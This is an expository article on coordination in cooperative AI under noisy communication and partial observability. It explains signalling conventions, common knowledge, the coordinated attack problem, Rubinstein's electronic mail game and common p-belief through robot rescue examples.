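# Coordination under noisy communication and partial observability in cooperative AI

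## What agents can misread, and what coordination depends on

Cooperative AI is the study of how artificial agents can work together, and with people, towards outcomes they all want. Agents that share a goal can still fail, even though they have no motive to cheat, because the best action for each agent depends on what its partner knows and will do.

Suppose two robots in a burning building face two doors, one leading out and the other into the fire. One robot, the scout, can see which door is safe but cannot open either. The other, the opener, can open a door but cannot see what is behind it. The scout can flash a lamp once or twice. Both robots succeed if the opener picks the safe door, and both fail if it picks the other.

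Game theorists call this a common-interest game because any outcome that is better for one player is better for the other. It is also the simplest kind of Lewis signalling game, named after the philosopher David Lewis. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) describe its parts in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*. The sender perceives the state of the world and follows a rule that maps states to signs. The receiver perceives only the signs and follows a rule that maps signs to acts. The match between act and state determines both players' payoffs. Lewis's example was the lantern code of the American Revolution, in which the sexton of a Boston church was to hang one lantern if the British came by land and two if they came by sea.

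The scout and the opener have two codes that work. One flash can mean the left-hand door and two the right-hand door, or the other way round. Either code leads the opener to the safe door every time, and nothing about the doors or the lamp favours one over the other. *A Tree Formulation for Signaling Games* (2013) gives the number of such codes as m!/(m − n)! for n states and m signals, so three doors and three signals allow six codes, while ten doors and ten signals allow more than 3.6 million. All of these codes work equally well, as long as both robots use the same one.

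Once they do, neither robot can gain by changing its rule alone, which makes the pair of rules a Nash equilibrium. Some useless pairs of rules are also Nash equilibria. If the scout always flashes once, whatever it sees, the lamp carries no information and the opener does best to ignore it. And if the opener ignores the lamp, the scout gains nothing by flashing differently. Settled behaviour therefore doesn't prove that two agents are communicating.

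A rule for using and reading signals, such as "one flash means left", is a convention. It works because the partners share it, though another rule would have worked as well. The idea goes back to Lewis's *Convention* (1969). Lewis's first definition was a regularity of behaviour in a recurring situation, where everyone conforms to the regularity, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform on condition that the others do. For example, the telephone system in Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents came to share the rule that the original caller would ring back. A rule that the called party would ring back could have worked as well. Lewis's fuller definition makes this arbitrariness explicit by requiring a possible alternative that people would prefer to follow if the others followed it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,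 *Convention*, 2007). It also requires all of this to be common knowledge, a term explained below.

Lewis's account is still arguably the received view among philosophers, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), but its common-knowledge requirement has critics. Planer and Godfrey-Smith recount how the philosopher Brian Skyrms dropped the requirement and showed that signalling can also arise through natural selection, imitation, or trial and error in individual learners. Robots that learned their lamp code by trial and error could use it perfectly without representing that another code was possible. Nothing would then prompt them to check whether a new partner uses the same code.

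### Kinds of error

Communication can fail because of the channel or because of the code. Planer and Godfrey-Smith distinguish the two by comparing the theories of Shannon and Lewis. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, assumed that there were senders and receivers and asked what kind of channel they need to communicate, while Lewis assumed a working channel and asked why anyone would send signals or act on them.

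Channel noise is the random loss or alteration of a message between sender and receiver. If smoke hides the lamp, the opener sees no flash and the message is lost. If smoke hides only the second of two flashes, the opener sees one flash, which is a valid signal for the wrong door.

The danger of losing a message is easy to underrate when silence has a meaning. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game used to test AI, players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another a limited number of hints. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) points out that experienced players' conventions also give meaning to the absence of a signal. If a certain situation calls for a hint and none comes, players can infer that they are in a different situation. If the scout's code were "flash for left, stay dark for right", a lost flash would send the opener through the right-hand door with no sign that anything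 had gone wrong.

In a convention mismatch, the message arrives intact but the sender and receiver give it different meanings. Suppose the scout flashes twice for "right", but the opener, built elsewhere, reads two flashes as "left". A brighter lamp would not help, because the opener already sees the flashes correctly. Having no lamp would be better, since the opener would sometimes avoid the fire by guessing, whereas with the codes reversed it walks into the fire every time.

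People who share an experience can still draw different precedents from it. Lewis imagines a telephone call that drops, after which the person who placed it rings back. The next day the other person places the call, and it drops again. Following precedent could mean that the same person rings back as before, or that whoever placed the call does. Both remember the first day correctly, but they may still both dial or both wait. Coordination can also fail without any message. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which robots learn to swerve either left or right, with the side settled at random in each training run, so robots from separate runs collide half the time.

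Agents can also make implementation errors, in which they do something other than what they intended. For example, the opener may decode the signal correctly and reach for the left-hand door, but slip and open the right-hand one. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* models this as a fixed probability that a player does the opposite of what it intends. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) gives an example with a different cause, in which someone intends to help but lacks the resources.

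A perception error occurs when an agent's partner mistakes its action for a different one. For example, the opener opens the correct door, but the scout's camera registers the wrong one. *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (2021) studies a repeated game in which each player receives only a private signal, good or bad, about what the other did. The model assigns separate probabilities to errors that affect one player and errors that affect both. After an error that affects only one player, the two have different histories of the same encounter.

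Finally, the agents may have different descriptions of the task. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of rescue robots from several manufacturers at an earthquake site, each with slightly different sensors or a slightly different interpretation of its surroundings. In the burning building, the opener's map might be out of date and show the right-hand door as bricked up. Both robots would take two flashes to mean "right", but the opener would still go left because its map shows no other way to go.

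### Which errors the agents can detect

An observer with a full record could tell these failures apart. The agents have much less to go on.

| Failure | What the agent that sends or acts can notice | What the agent that receives or watches can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Lost message | Nothing, unless it was expecting a reply | A gap, if a message was due and silence has no meaning of its own |
| Altered message | Nothing, unless the receiver repeats the message back | A fault, if what arrives is not a valid signal; otherwise nothing |
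| Convention mismatch | A bad outcome, if it can see outcomes | A bad outcome, if it can see outcomes |
| Implementation error | Often its own slip | An unexpected action, with no sign of whether the partner meant it |
| Perception error | Nothing, until the partner reacts oddly | Nothing, since a false observation looks like a true one |
| Differing descriptions | Outcomes or behaviour that do not fit its own description | The same |

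A single wrong choice of door is consistent with nearly every row of the table, but repetition helps distinguish some of the causes. Agents that meet often and can see the results can separate channel noise from convention mismatch, because smoke and slipping wheels spoil a round only now and then, while a reversed code spoils every round. Perception errors are harder to identify because the agent that made one has no trace of it in its own record. The partners would have to compare records over the same unreliable channel.

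Differences between agents' descriptions of the task may be the hardest misreading for them to catch. *Adaptation Procedure in Misinformation Games* (2024) separates players who "know that they do not know" the true game from players who "do not know that they do not know". An agent that knows it may be wrong can consider several possible tasks. If it also has a noise model, a probability distribution over how its observations differ from the truth, it can judge how far to trust its own description. An agent that is unaware of its ignorance has no reason to doubt its description, so when its partner behaves strangely, the natural explanation is that the partner made the mistake.

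### Partial observability, and actions as signals

The scout and the opener need a signal because neither can both see the danger and act on it. This is an example of partial observability, in which each agent receives only some of the information relevant to the team's choice, and different agents may receive different parts. Researchers usually model this as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, in which the agents share one reward and each sees only part of the state.

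Information can be missing for different reasons. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Hanabi with a shared workspace such as a kitchen. In Hanabi, the rules hide a fixed set of cards, but every player's moves stay visible. In a shared workspace, a partner can walk out of view, and the agent then loses track of where its partner is, what its partner has just done and which job its partner means to do next. What is hidden also changes as both of them move.

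When agents have no signalling channel, or too few signals, they can still learn from watching each other. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) explains that a hint in the card game Hanabi has two levels of meaning. The first is its literal content, for example that two particular cards are red, which would be just as informative if the player had chosen the hint at random. The second is what a partner can infer from the player's choice of that hint over others. This inference depends on how the player makes choices, so it is where conventions enter. Physical movement works in a similar way. Roboticists speak of legibility, which *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (2025) describes as the property of a reaching motion that lets an observer infer which object the arm is going for.

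An agent's action reveals nothing about what the agent saw if it would have taken the same action regardless. In an example from *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), Alice and Bob each see one half of a two-part state, and one action is right in every combination but one. That action is Alice's best choice whatever her half shows, so Bob learns nothing about her half when she takes it. If she instead reported her confidence in that action, Bob could work out the whole state.

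*Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey of communication among agents built on language models, warns that agents that infer intentions from each other's behaviour may misjudge or over-interpret it. An implementation error spoils the action, and a partner that thinks the action was deliberate also draws a false conclusion about what the agent knew.

### Mutual knowledge and common knowledge

Suppose now that an engineer sends the lamp code to each robot separately. Both know the code, but the scout can't tell whether the opener received its copy. A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone in the group knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

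The difference between mutual and common knowledge can change what someone does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes an old puzzle about a barbecue where two of the diners, here called Ann and Ben, have sauce on their faces. Diners can see each other's faces but not their own, so they all know that at least one face is messy, which makes this fact mutual knowledge. But Ann doesn't know whether her own face is messy. If it were clean, Ben would see only clean faces, so she can't be sure he knows that at least one face is messy.

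The cook now announces that at least one diner is messy, and promises to keep ringing the dinner bell until everyone who is messy has wiped their face. Everyone at the table already knew that at least one diner was messy. At the first ring nobody moves. Ann can then reason that if her own face were clean, Ben would have seen no messy face, concluded that the cook meant him, and reached for a napkin at once. He did not, so her face must be messy too. Ben reasons in the same way about Ann, and at the second ring both pick up their napkins. Without the announcement, neither could have worked this out, however many times the bell rang. The cook's public announcement turned mutual knowledge into common knowledge, which allowed each diner to learn from the other's failure to move.

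If an engineer announces the lamp code to both robots at once, and each can observe the other receiving it, the code becomes common knowledge, meaning that each robot knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Messages over an unreliable channel cannot achieve this, because the last confirmation may always have been lost. Agents may not need the whole chain in practice. Lewis thought that people rarely hold expectations about one another's expectations beyond about the fourth level.

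The task description, too, may or may not be common knowledge. It is reasonable to assume that it is in Hanabi, because everyone plays by the same printed rules. Anwar and colleagues observe that for agents that different companies train in simulation, this means assuming that every company has an exact copy of the same simulator.

### Self-play, cross-play and zero-shot coordination

Whether two agents share a convention depends largely on how they learned it. Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself or with the partners it trained with. Cross-play means testing together agents that trained separately. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, note that standard training methods tend to produce arbitrary conventions that work well inside the training group and fail with unfamiliar partners. For example, one scout and opener may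 learn to use one flash for left, while another pair learns to use it for right. Both pairs always find the safe door in self-play, but if they swap openers, neither pair ever finds it.

Zero-shot coordination is coordination with a separately trained partner at the first meeting, without practising together. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of self-driving cars from different firms that meet in traffic. The firms may agree beforehand on a general method for training their cars, but not on the strategies that the training produces. Two cars that meet on a narrow road cannot learn through repeated failures that they follow different rules, because the first failure may be a collision.

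## Working out whether partners can be certain enough to act together

Two cars that follow the same rule for narrow roads can still both stop if each is unsure whether the other car has seen it. An agent that shares a convention with its partner knows what a signal means, but may not know whether the partner received the signal and is about to act on it. How sure the agent has to be depends mostly on how much it could lose by acting alone.

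### The coordinated attack problem

The standard example comes from the computer scientist Jim Gray, and Halpern and Moses analysed it in detail in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990). Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops above a valley where the enemy waits. If both attack at the same time they win, but if one attacks alone it loses. The generals have no prior plan, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger, who takes an hour to make the journey and may be captured by the enemy. On this particular night, every messenger gets through.

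General A sends word to attack at dawn, and General B receives it. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, so A won't attack yet. B sends the messenger back with a confirmation. When it arrives, A knows that B knows. But B can't tell whether it arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it. So A has to confirm the confirmation, which leaves A with the same doubt B had. Each message that arrives adds one level of "A knows that B knows", and whoever sent the last message is always unsure whether it arrived.

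No cleverer exchange would help, because any protocol that guarantees neither general attacks alone also prevents them from attacking together. Suppose that under such a protocol they attack on some night after k + 1 messages have arrived. The general who sent the last message doesn't know whether it arrived, and so would have attacked even if it had been lost. The other general would then have attacked too, because the protocol never leaves anyone attacking alone, so k messages would have been enough. Repeating the argument removes the remaining messages one by one, until the generals would attack even if none had arrived. But with no messages B has never heard of the plan and can't attack, so under such a protocol neither general ever attacks.

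Halpern and Moses show that when k diners at the barbecue have messy faces, k levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows" are enough for the diners to work out who is messy, but k − 1 levels are not. No finite number of levels is enough for the generals.

### What a channel can and cannot make common

Halpern and Moses derive the generals' failure from a more general theorem. It assumes that at any moment, possibly no further message will ever arrive, and that an agent that has received nothing for a while can't rule out that nobody else has either. Under these assumptions, a fact is common knowledge at a given time only if it would have been common knowledge at that time with no messages at all. They also prove that the generals can attack safely only when the attack itself is common knowledge. The generals would not attack without messages, so the attack can't become common knowledge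 through messages, and they can never attack safely.

The theorem does not rule out common knowledge of facts that agents can learn without messages. If all agents can see one perfectly accurate clock, then at five o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five o'clock. Agents can also have common knowledge of whatever their designers installed in all of them before deployment, provided it is common knowledge that all of them have it. Generals who had agreed before parting to attack at five could therefore do so. Designers should install as much of the plan as they can in advance and use messages only for what nobody could have known beforehand. In Morris and Shin's version of the story (*Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, 1996), the generals have such a fact to communicate, because only one of them learns whether the enemy is unprepared, and an attack on a prepared enemy fails.

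Uncertain delivery times can prevent common knowledge, just as lost messages can. Halpern and Moses imagine two robots, R2 and D2, on a link that never loses messages but delivers each one either at once or after a fixed delay, say one second. R2 sends a message without a timestamp and must wait one second to be sure that D2 has it. D2 can't tell whether the message was delayed, so it must wait one second after receiving it to be sure that R2 knows it arrived. Because the message may have taken a second to arrive, R2 must wait two seconds after sending it to be sure that D2 knows this. Each further level of knowledge takes another second, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the robots never reach it. If delivery always took exactly one second, or if the robots shared a clock and R2 timestamped the message, its content would be common knowledge one second after it was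 sent.

Because real clocks and delays are never exact, strictly speaking no new fact ever becomes common knowledge in a practical system, or even among people in the same room. Halpern and Moses answer that few tasks need agents to act at exactly the same moment, and they define weaker forms of common knowledge for the tasks that don't. For actions that agents would not take without any messages, the table shows the kinds of coordination that messages can guarantee.

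| What the agents must guarantee | Messages may never arrive | Messages always arrive, with no time limit | Messages always arrive within a known time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting at exactly the same moment (common knowledge) | No | No | Only with a perfectly shared clock or an exactly known delay |
| Acting within a fixed time of each other (ε-common knowledge, where ε is the length of time) | No | No | Yes |
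| If one acts, the other does so sooner or later (eventual common knowledge) | No | Yes | Yes |

Agents can also aim to act when their own clocks show the same reading, which requires what Halpern and Moses call timestamped common knowledge. If messages arrive within a known time and the clocks never differ by more than a known amount, the sender can include in its message a clock reading by which the message is certain to have arrived. Each agent acts when its own clock shows that reading, so they act as closely together as their clocks agree. In a protocol that runs in phases, the phase number can serve as the clock.

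Small gaps in timing may still matter if the agents act during them. The sites of a distributed database usually record a transaction at slightly different moments, and their histories are inconsistent in between. Halpern and Moses argue that agents can safely behave as if they had common knowledge when nothing they will ever observe could contradict that assumption.

Gonczarowski and Moses (2023) go further in *Common Knowledge, Regained* and change the definition of common knowledge. Their definition doesn't require everyone to come to know the fact at the same instant, and instead ties each agent's knowledge to an event in that agent's own history. When A sends a message, she knows that B, on receiving it, will know that A knew the fact when she sent it, and so on. They apply this to two generals who want to attack at sundown and need an hour to prepare. At noon one of them learns that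 conditions are good and sends an emissary, who always arrives but takes between one and two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock. Common knowledge does not arise before sundown under the old definition, but it does under the new one, and each general can safely start to prepare on sending or receiving the news. The new definition requires co-occurrence, which means that the sending and the receipt either both happen or neither does. A channel that loses messages breaks this condition, so the new definition does not help Gray's generals.

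In the first column of the table, then, relaxing the deadline doesn't help, but giving up the guarantee does. Halpern and Moses remark that if the messenger usually gets through, it is easy to design a protocol under which, if one general attacks, the other very probably attacks too. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein raised the separate question of whether agents would follow such a protocol, using the electronic mail game.

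### The electronic mail game

Suppose a scout robot and its partner are looking for a survivor in a collapsed building. The survivor is either on the open floor or under a concrete slab. Each robot can search the floor or try to lift the slab, and both jobs require two robots. A robot that tries to lift the slab alone damages itself, while one that searches alone only wastes time. Rubinstein's payoffs fit this scenario.

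| | Survivor on the floor | Survivor under the slab |
|---|---|---|
| Both search | M each | 0 each |
| Both lift | 0 each | M each |
| One lifts, the other searches | −L for the lifter, 0 for the searcher | −L for the lifter, 0 for the searcher |

Here L > M > 0, so lifting alone loses more than success gains. The survivor is under the slab with probability p < 1/2, and only the scout can hear where the survivor is. If the survivor is under the slab, the scout's computer automatically sends a message to the partner's computer, which automatically confirms it. The scout's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message is lost with probability ε, and the exchange stops when one is lost. The robots can't interfere with the exchange. Each robot sees how many messages its own computer has sent, then chooses what to do.

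If it were common knowledge that the survivor was under the slab, the robots could lift the slab together, and neither would have a reason to do anything else. But they still search the floor even after a thousand messages, when the chain of "I know that you know" is about a thousand levels long and they seem very close to common knowledge. They do so for the following reasons.

A scout that has sent no messages knows that the survivor is on the floor, so it searches. (With Rubinstein's payoffs the robots could also be stuck in a pointless equilibrium where both lift although nobody is under the slab. The theorem sets this case aside.)

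A partner that has sent no messages has received none either. Either the survivor is on the floor, which has prior probability 1 − p, or the survivor is under the slab and the scout's message was lost, which has prior probability pε. Because p is below one half, the floor is much more likely. If the survivor is on the floor, the scout is searching and a partner that lifts loses L, so the partner searches.

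Now take a scout that has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either its message went missing, with probability ε, or the message arrived and the confirmation went missing, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The probability that its own message was the one that went missing is

z = ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1 / (2 − ε).

The probability z that the message went missing is always more than one half, because the confirmation could only have gone missing if the message had first got through. If the message went missing, the partner has heard nothing and is searching. Lifting therefore brings the scout at most (1 − z)M − zL, which is negative because z is larger than 1 − z and L is larger than M. Searching brings 0, so the scout searches, even though it is certain that the survivor is under the slab.

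The partner that has sent one confirmation and heard nothing back is in the same position. With probability z, its confirmation was lost, in which case the scout is in the situation just described and searches. So the partner searches too. The value of z doesn't depend on how many messages have been sent, so the same reasoning shows that neither the scout nor the partner lifts after any number of messages. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes the result as a discontinuity, because lifting is an equilibrium under common knowledge but not under any finite number of levels of knowledge.

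The argument depends on how large the loss L from lifting alone is relative to the gain M from lifting together. A robot that would be lifting alone with probability z refuses only if zL > (1 − z)M, which works out to L > (1 − ε)M. If L were clearly smaller than M, refusal would not spread beyond the partner that has received no message.

### How sure each partner has to be

Suppose a robot knows the survivor is under the slab and assigns probability q to its partner lifting. Its expected payoff is qM − (1 − q)L from lifting and 0 from searching, so lifting is worthwhile if q is at least L/(M + L). This is the game's risk threshold, which is 2/3 when M = 1 and L = 2.

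*Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) gives a formula for symmetric games in which two players each choose a cautious or a bold action and want to match. Let a be a player's payoff when both are cautious, d the payoff when both are bold, b the payoff for being cautious against a bold partner, and c the payoff for being bold against a cautious one. A player should be bold only if it thinks the probability that its partner will be bold is at least (a − c) / ((a − c) + (d − b)). If this threshold is above one half, a player who thinks its partner is equally likely to do either should be cautious, and caution is called risk-dominant. Caution can be risk-dominant even when both players would do better by being bold. In one of Morris's examples, each player gets 9 if both are bold, 0 for being cautious whatever the partner does, and −10 for being bold alone. The threshold is 10/19,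 so caution is narrowly risk-dominant.

Meeting the threshold is harder than it looks, because the partner has a threshold as well. The scout must think it likely that the partner will lift, which requires the partner to think it likely that the scout will lift, and so on. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, found the form of belief that fits this situation. A fact is common p-belief if each agent gives it a probability of p or more, each gives a probability of p or more to all of them being that confident, and so on without end. (This p is a level of belief and has nothing to do with the prior probability p in the mail game.)

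An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. *Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) states that a fact is common p-belief exactly when some p-evident event has happened during which everyone believes the fact with probability at least p. The cook's announcement at the barbecue is the extreme case, since everyone present is certain that it has happened and of what it implies. A designer who wants to know whether agents can be confident enough to act can therefore look for one such event and check each agent's belief in it, rather than trying to check an endless list of beliefs one by one.

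The mail game has no such event for any p of one half or more. Any set of outcomes in which the survivor is under the slab includes one with the fewest messages. When that outcome occurs, one of the robots can't distinguish it from the outcome with one message fewer, which is more likely and lies outside the set. That robot therefore gives the set a probability below one half, however many messages were sent.

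Morris also shows that common p-belief determines behaviour exactly, at least in games where caution is the best choice whatever the partner does if the bold action cannot succeed. With a risk threshold of q, there is an equilibrium in which each player is bold when it believes, with probability at least q, that it is common q-belief that the bold action can succeed. No player who reasons consistently about the other would be bold more often than that. For larger games with finitely many players and actions, Morris and Shin report that common p-belief with p close enough to 1 is necessary and sufficient for approximate coordination.

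That limit on actions matters when agents have to settle on a convention. Morris and Shin consider agents who each choose from a continuous range of actions and want to match the others as closely as possible, though some choices are better for everyone than others. If the best choice is common knowledge, the agents can all make it. If there is only common p-belief about it, then however close p is to 1, the game has one equilibrium, in which the agents take the same action regardless of which choice is best. Near-certainty about which convention is best may therefore not be enough for agents to adopt it.

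### Why many rounds of "I believe that you believe" can fall short

Morris calls a fact iterated p-belief if the scout thinks it likely, thinks it likely that its partner thinks so, thinks it likely that the partner thinks it likely that the scout thinks so, and so on, and the same holds starting from the partner. This condition is the same as common p-belief when p = 1, but weaker for any lower p.

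Morris gives an example with six equally likely situations, numbered 1 to 6, and a fact that is true in situations 1, 2 and 3. The scout can identify situations 3 and 4 but cannot tell 1 from 2, or 5 from 6. Its partner can tell only whether the situation is in the group 1, 3 and 4 or the group 2, 5 and 6. Here p is 0.6 and the actual situation is 3.

The scout is certain of the fact. The partner considers situations 1, 3 and 4 possible, and the fact is true in two of them, so the partner gives it a probability of 2/3. The scout knows this. The partner also gives a probability of 2/3 to the scout being confident that the partner believes the fact, because this holds in situations 3 and 4. They can keep reasoning about each other's beliefs in this way indefinitely, and no probability will fall below 0.6.

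However, the partner believes the fact because of situations 1 and 3, and it believes that the scout is confident of its belief because of situations 3 and 4. Both are true only in situation 3, which the partner gives a probability of just 1/3. Common p-belief fails here at the third level because it requires each agent to be confident of everything at the previous level together. An agent deciding whether to lift needs this stronger condition, because its partner will lift only if all the partner's reasons hold at once.

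For any two probabilities above one half, Morris constructs cases in which a fact is almost always iterated p-belief at the higher probability but never common p-belief at the lower. For 0.999 and 0.501, his construction has about 5 × 10^13213 situations, although the only proven minimum is nine. In a system with few situations, high enough iterated belief does imply common belief at any chosen probability, but an engineer who checks only a few levels of iterated belief in a large system has no such assurance.

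Iterated belief does matter for agents that learn by repeatedly adjusting to each other. Morris studies players who, after many rounds, switch to the best response to what the other has been doing. In a version of the mail game where the threshold is above one half, players who start out acting boldly at nearly every message count stop doing so at one more count with each adjustment. Agents trained against each other in this way might coordinate well early in training and then gradually stop.

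### Why fewer confirmations can be better

In the mail game, let M = 1, L = 2, p = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, so the channel delivers 99% of messages. With endless automatic confirmations, both robots always search. They succeed when the survivor is on the floor, which happens 70% of the time, and gain nothing otherwise, so each expects a payoff of 0.7.

Now let the scout's computer send one message when the survivor is under the slab, and remove all confirmations. The scout lifts whenever the survivor is under the slab, and the partner lifts whenever the message arrives. If the message arrives, the partner knows both where the survivor is and that the scout is lifting, so it should lift. If nothing arrives, the survivor is almost certainly on the floor, and the partner should search. The scout doesn't know whether its message arrived, but it gives this a probability of 1 − ε = 0.99, far above its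 threshold of L/(M + L) = 2/3. Neither robot can do better by changing its behaviour, so this is an equilibrium. The scout expects

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2) = 0.991.

The partner expects 0.997, because it never lifts alone. A perfect channel would give each of them 1.

In Monderer and Samet's terms, the arrival of the message is now a 0.99-evident event, because when it happens, the partner is certain of it and the scout believes it with probability 0.99. The scout expects no confirmation, so hearing nothing doesn't change its confidence. If it did expect one, it would infer from the same silence that the message or its confirmation had been lost, and its confidence that the partner had the message would drop from 0.99 to just under one half. As Morris points out, extra information can therefore reduce common p-belief.

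When the computers stop after at most n messages, the same reasoning shows that a robot that misses a message it could have received will not lift. The best the robots can do is to lift together only if all n messages arrive. When the survivor is under the slab, this happens with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is 99% for one message, 98% for two, 90% for ten and 37% for a hundred.

If agents decide for themselves whether acting is worth the risk, a designer should give them the information they need in as few steps as possible, without making them wait for confirmation. The system can still log confirmations for later inspection, as long as the agents don't see them before deciding. This advice has several limits.

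If the channel drops too many messages, sending one isn't enough. With M = 1 and L = 2, the scout stops lifting once more than a third go missing. Confirmations would not help, because whoever sends the last message faces the same odds. Sending several copies at once, without waiting for replies, would raise the chance that at least one arrives.

The robots may also differ in how much loss they can tolerate. With a single message, only the scout risks lifting alone. If the design allows one confirmation, the scout lifts only after receiving it, so the partner bears that risk instead. The scout's expected payoff is then 0.994, and the partner's is 0.988. This may be worth a slightly lower chance of rescue if the scout is the more expensive machine.

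With more than two agents, extra confirmations may make collective action more likely, or make it possible where it was not before. This is because many players can coordinate on equilibria in which each needs only a few of the available confirmations from the others, as De Jaegher (2015) shows in *Beneficial long communication in the multiplayer electronic mail game*.

Finally, the robots may follow a rule that their designer chose for the good of the team. Morris and Shin analyse this case for their generals. Let δ be the probability that the enemy is prepared. If the messenger is reliable enough, the best joint rule is for the informed general to attack whenever the enemy is unprepared, and for the other to attack after receiving at least one message. Generals who obey this rule ignore the confirmations, so they attack together with probability (1 − δ)(1 − ε) even if the exchange of confirmations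 is endless, whereas neither would attack if each chose for itself.

Coordination is easier to sustain in teams with one shared reward than the mail game suggests. In that game, a robot that searches while its partner lifts alone loses nothing. Suppose instead that any lone attempt costs both robots 2, and that the partner lifts on receiving any message. A scout that has heard no confirmation expects −0.51 from lifting, since its partner may not have the message, and −0.99 from searching, since its partner may lift alone. It therefore lifts, and the unravelling never starts. Both robots always searching is still an equilibrium, so a shared reward makes the lifting rule stable but does not ensure that the agents find it.

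Even the best rule sometimes leaves a robot lifting alone. In the one-message design, this happens in 1% of the cases where the survivor is under the slab. Gray's problem implies that no design can prevent this entirely unless the robots never lift. Morris and Shin note that computer scientists often want a guarantee about the worst case, not just a good average.

### When the noise is in the payoffs

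Doubt about a partner can also spread when no messages are lost, if each agent measures the value of acting with a small error. Carlsson and van Damme introduced games of this kind, called global games, in 1993. Suppose that lifting together is worth x to each robot, lifting alone is worth x − 1, and searching is worth 0. If both robots knew x exactly and it was between 0 and 1, they could settle on either lifting or searching. Suppose instead that each robot measures x separately, with a small random error. A robot that measures below 0 won't lift. One that measures slightly above 0 thinks there is about an even chance that its partner measured less, so it expects lifting to be worth about x − ½ at best, and it won't lift either. The same reasoning then applies to slightly higher measurements, and so on upwards. Similarly, a robot that measures above 1 lifts whatever its partner does, so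 one that measures slightly below 1 lifts too, and so on downwards. The two chains of reasoning meet at ½, where a robot that gives its partner even odds of lifting is indifferent. The robots therefore follow a threshold rule, lifting if they measure above ½ and searching if they measure below it. When x is between 0 and ½, they pass up a rescue that would have benefited both.

Kajii and Morris show why so little noise has such a large effect, using an example in which two people each observe a number and the numbers differ by at most a tiny amount. If the numbers were always equal, anything true about them would be common p-belief, but if they can differ even slightly, no event that rules out even a short stretch of the range is common p-belief for p above one half. For robots with separate sensors, more precise sensors therefore don't restore the choice between lifting and searching, but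 a single measurement would if both robots received it and each knew that the other did.

### Whether real agents reason this way

The most common objection to the mail game is that nobody would refuse to act after a thousand confirmations. Rubinstein agreed and suggested that the paradox arises because game theory uses mathematical induction and people do not. Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, turns this suggestion into a model in which each player can carry out only a limited number of steps of reasoning and believes that its partner can carry out fewer. A level-0 player attacks without reasoning. A level-1 player responds to that behaviour and refuses to attack only if it has sent no messages. Players at higher levels respond to a mixture of the levels below them.

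The outcome depends on how players imagine that mixture. If all players think their partner is exactly one level below them, the number of messages they need grows without limit as their level rises. If they think much lower levels are also reasonably likely, the refusal to attack stops spreading, and players of every level attack beyond some fixed number of messages. Strzalecki's payoffs are 1 for a joint attack on a weak enemy and −2 for a failed one, so the threshold is again 2/3. The result holds even if some players have unlimited reasoning, as long as they make up less than a third of the population and know their share.

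This is a good explanation of why people may coordinate, but it is less useful to a designer of artificial agents. It assumes that the level-0 player attacks, and Strzalecki acknowledges that if that player refuses, there is an equilibrium in which everyone refuses. The explanation also requires players to think that their partners reason less deeply than they do, and two copies of the same program have no reason to think this if they know they are copies.

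Laboratory evidence supports both sides. Strzalecki summarises a 2003 report by Colin Camerer of an experiment in which people repeatedly played a version of the mail game with changing partners. In the early rounds, few refused to attack, and nobody refused after six or more messages. Over time, people waited for more messages before attacking, until they wanted more than the experiment allowed. This fits the gradual unravelling that Morris describes for players who adjust to each other. However, the experiment capped the number of messages, which formally changes the game, and Strzalecki notes that people have behaved differently in similar coordination games.

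People may also be too willing to act. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020) reports an experiment with a simpler coordination game, without a long exchange of messages. Its authors believe that participants tried to coordinate as soon as they shared some knowledge, and that they could not in effect tell a moderate number of levels of shared knowledge from common knowledge. Such a person would attack where a fully rational partner would hold back. An agent that works with people therefore can't assume they will be as cautious as they should be in theory.

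Another objection is that the messages are automatic. Real agents usually choose whether to reply, and they know roughly how long a reply should take. Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, finds that the result still holds when the timing of messages is more realistic, and when there are more than two players, if they meet publicly but never all together. Morris says only that the result may hold when messages are voluntary.

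Voluntary replies can help in at least one way. Suppose the scout and its partner have a convention that nobody confirms anything. The scout then expects silence, so it remains 99% sure that its message arrived, and it lifts. The partner gains nothing by confirming, since the scout will lift anyway. The result is the same as the one-message design, but it depends on what the robots expect of each other. It would fail with a partner from another manufacturer whose convention was to confirm everything and lift only after a further reply.

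## Planning when each agent has its own noisy view

The robots in the mail game made a single decision about a fact that the scout knew for certain. Most teams have to act repeatedly, and each member gathers its own unreliable evidence. They have to plan how long to gather evidence and what each agent should do after anything it might observe, given that its partner may have observed something different.

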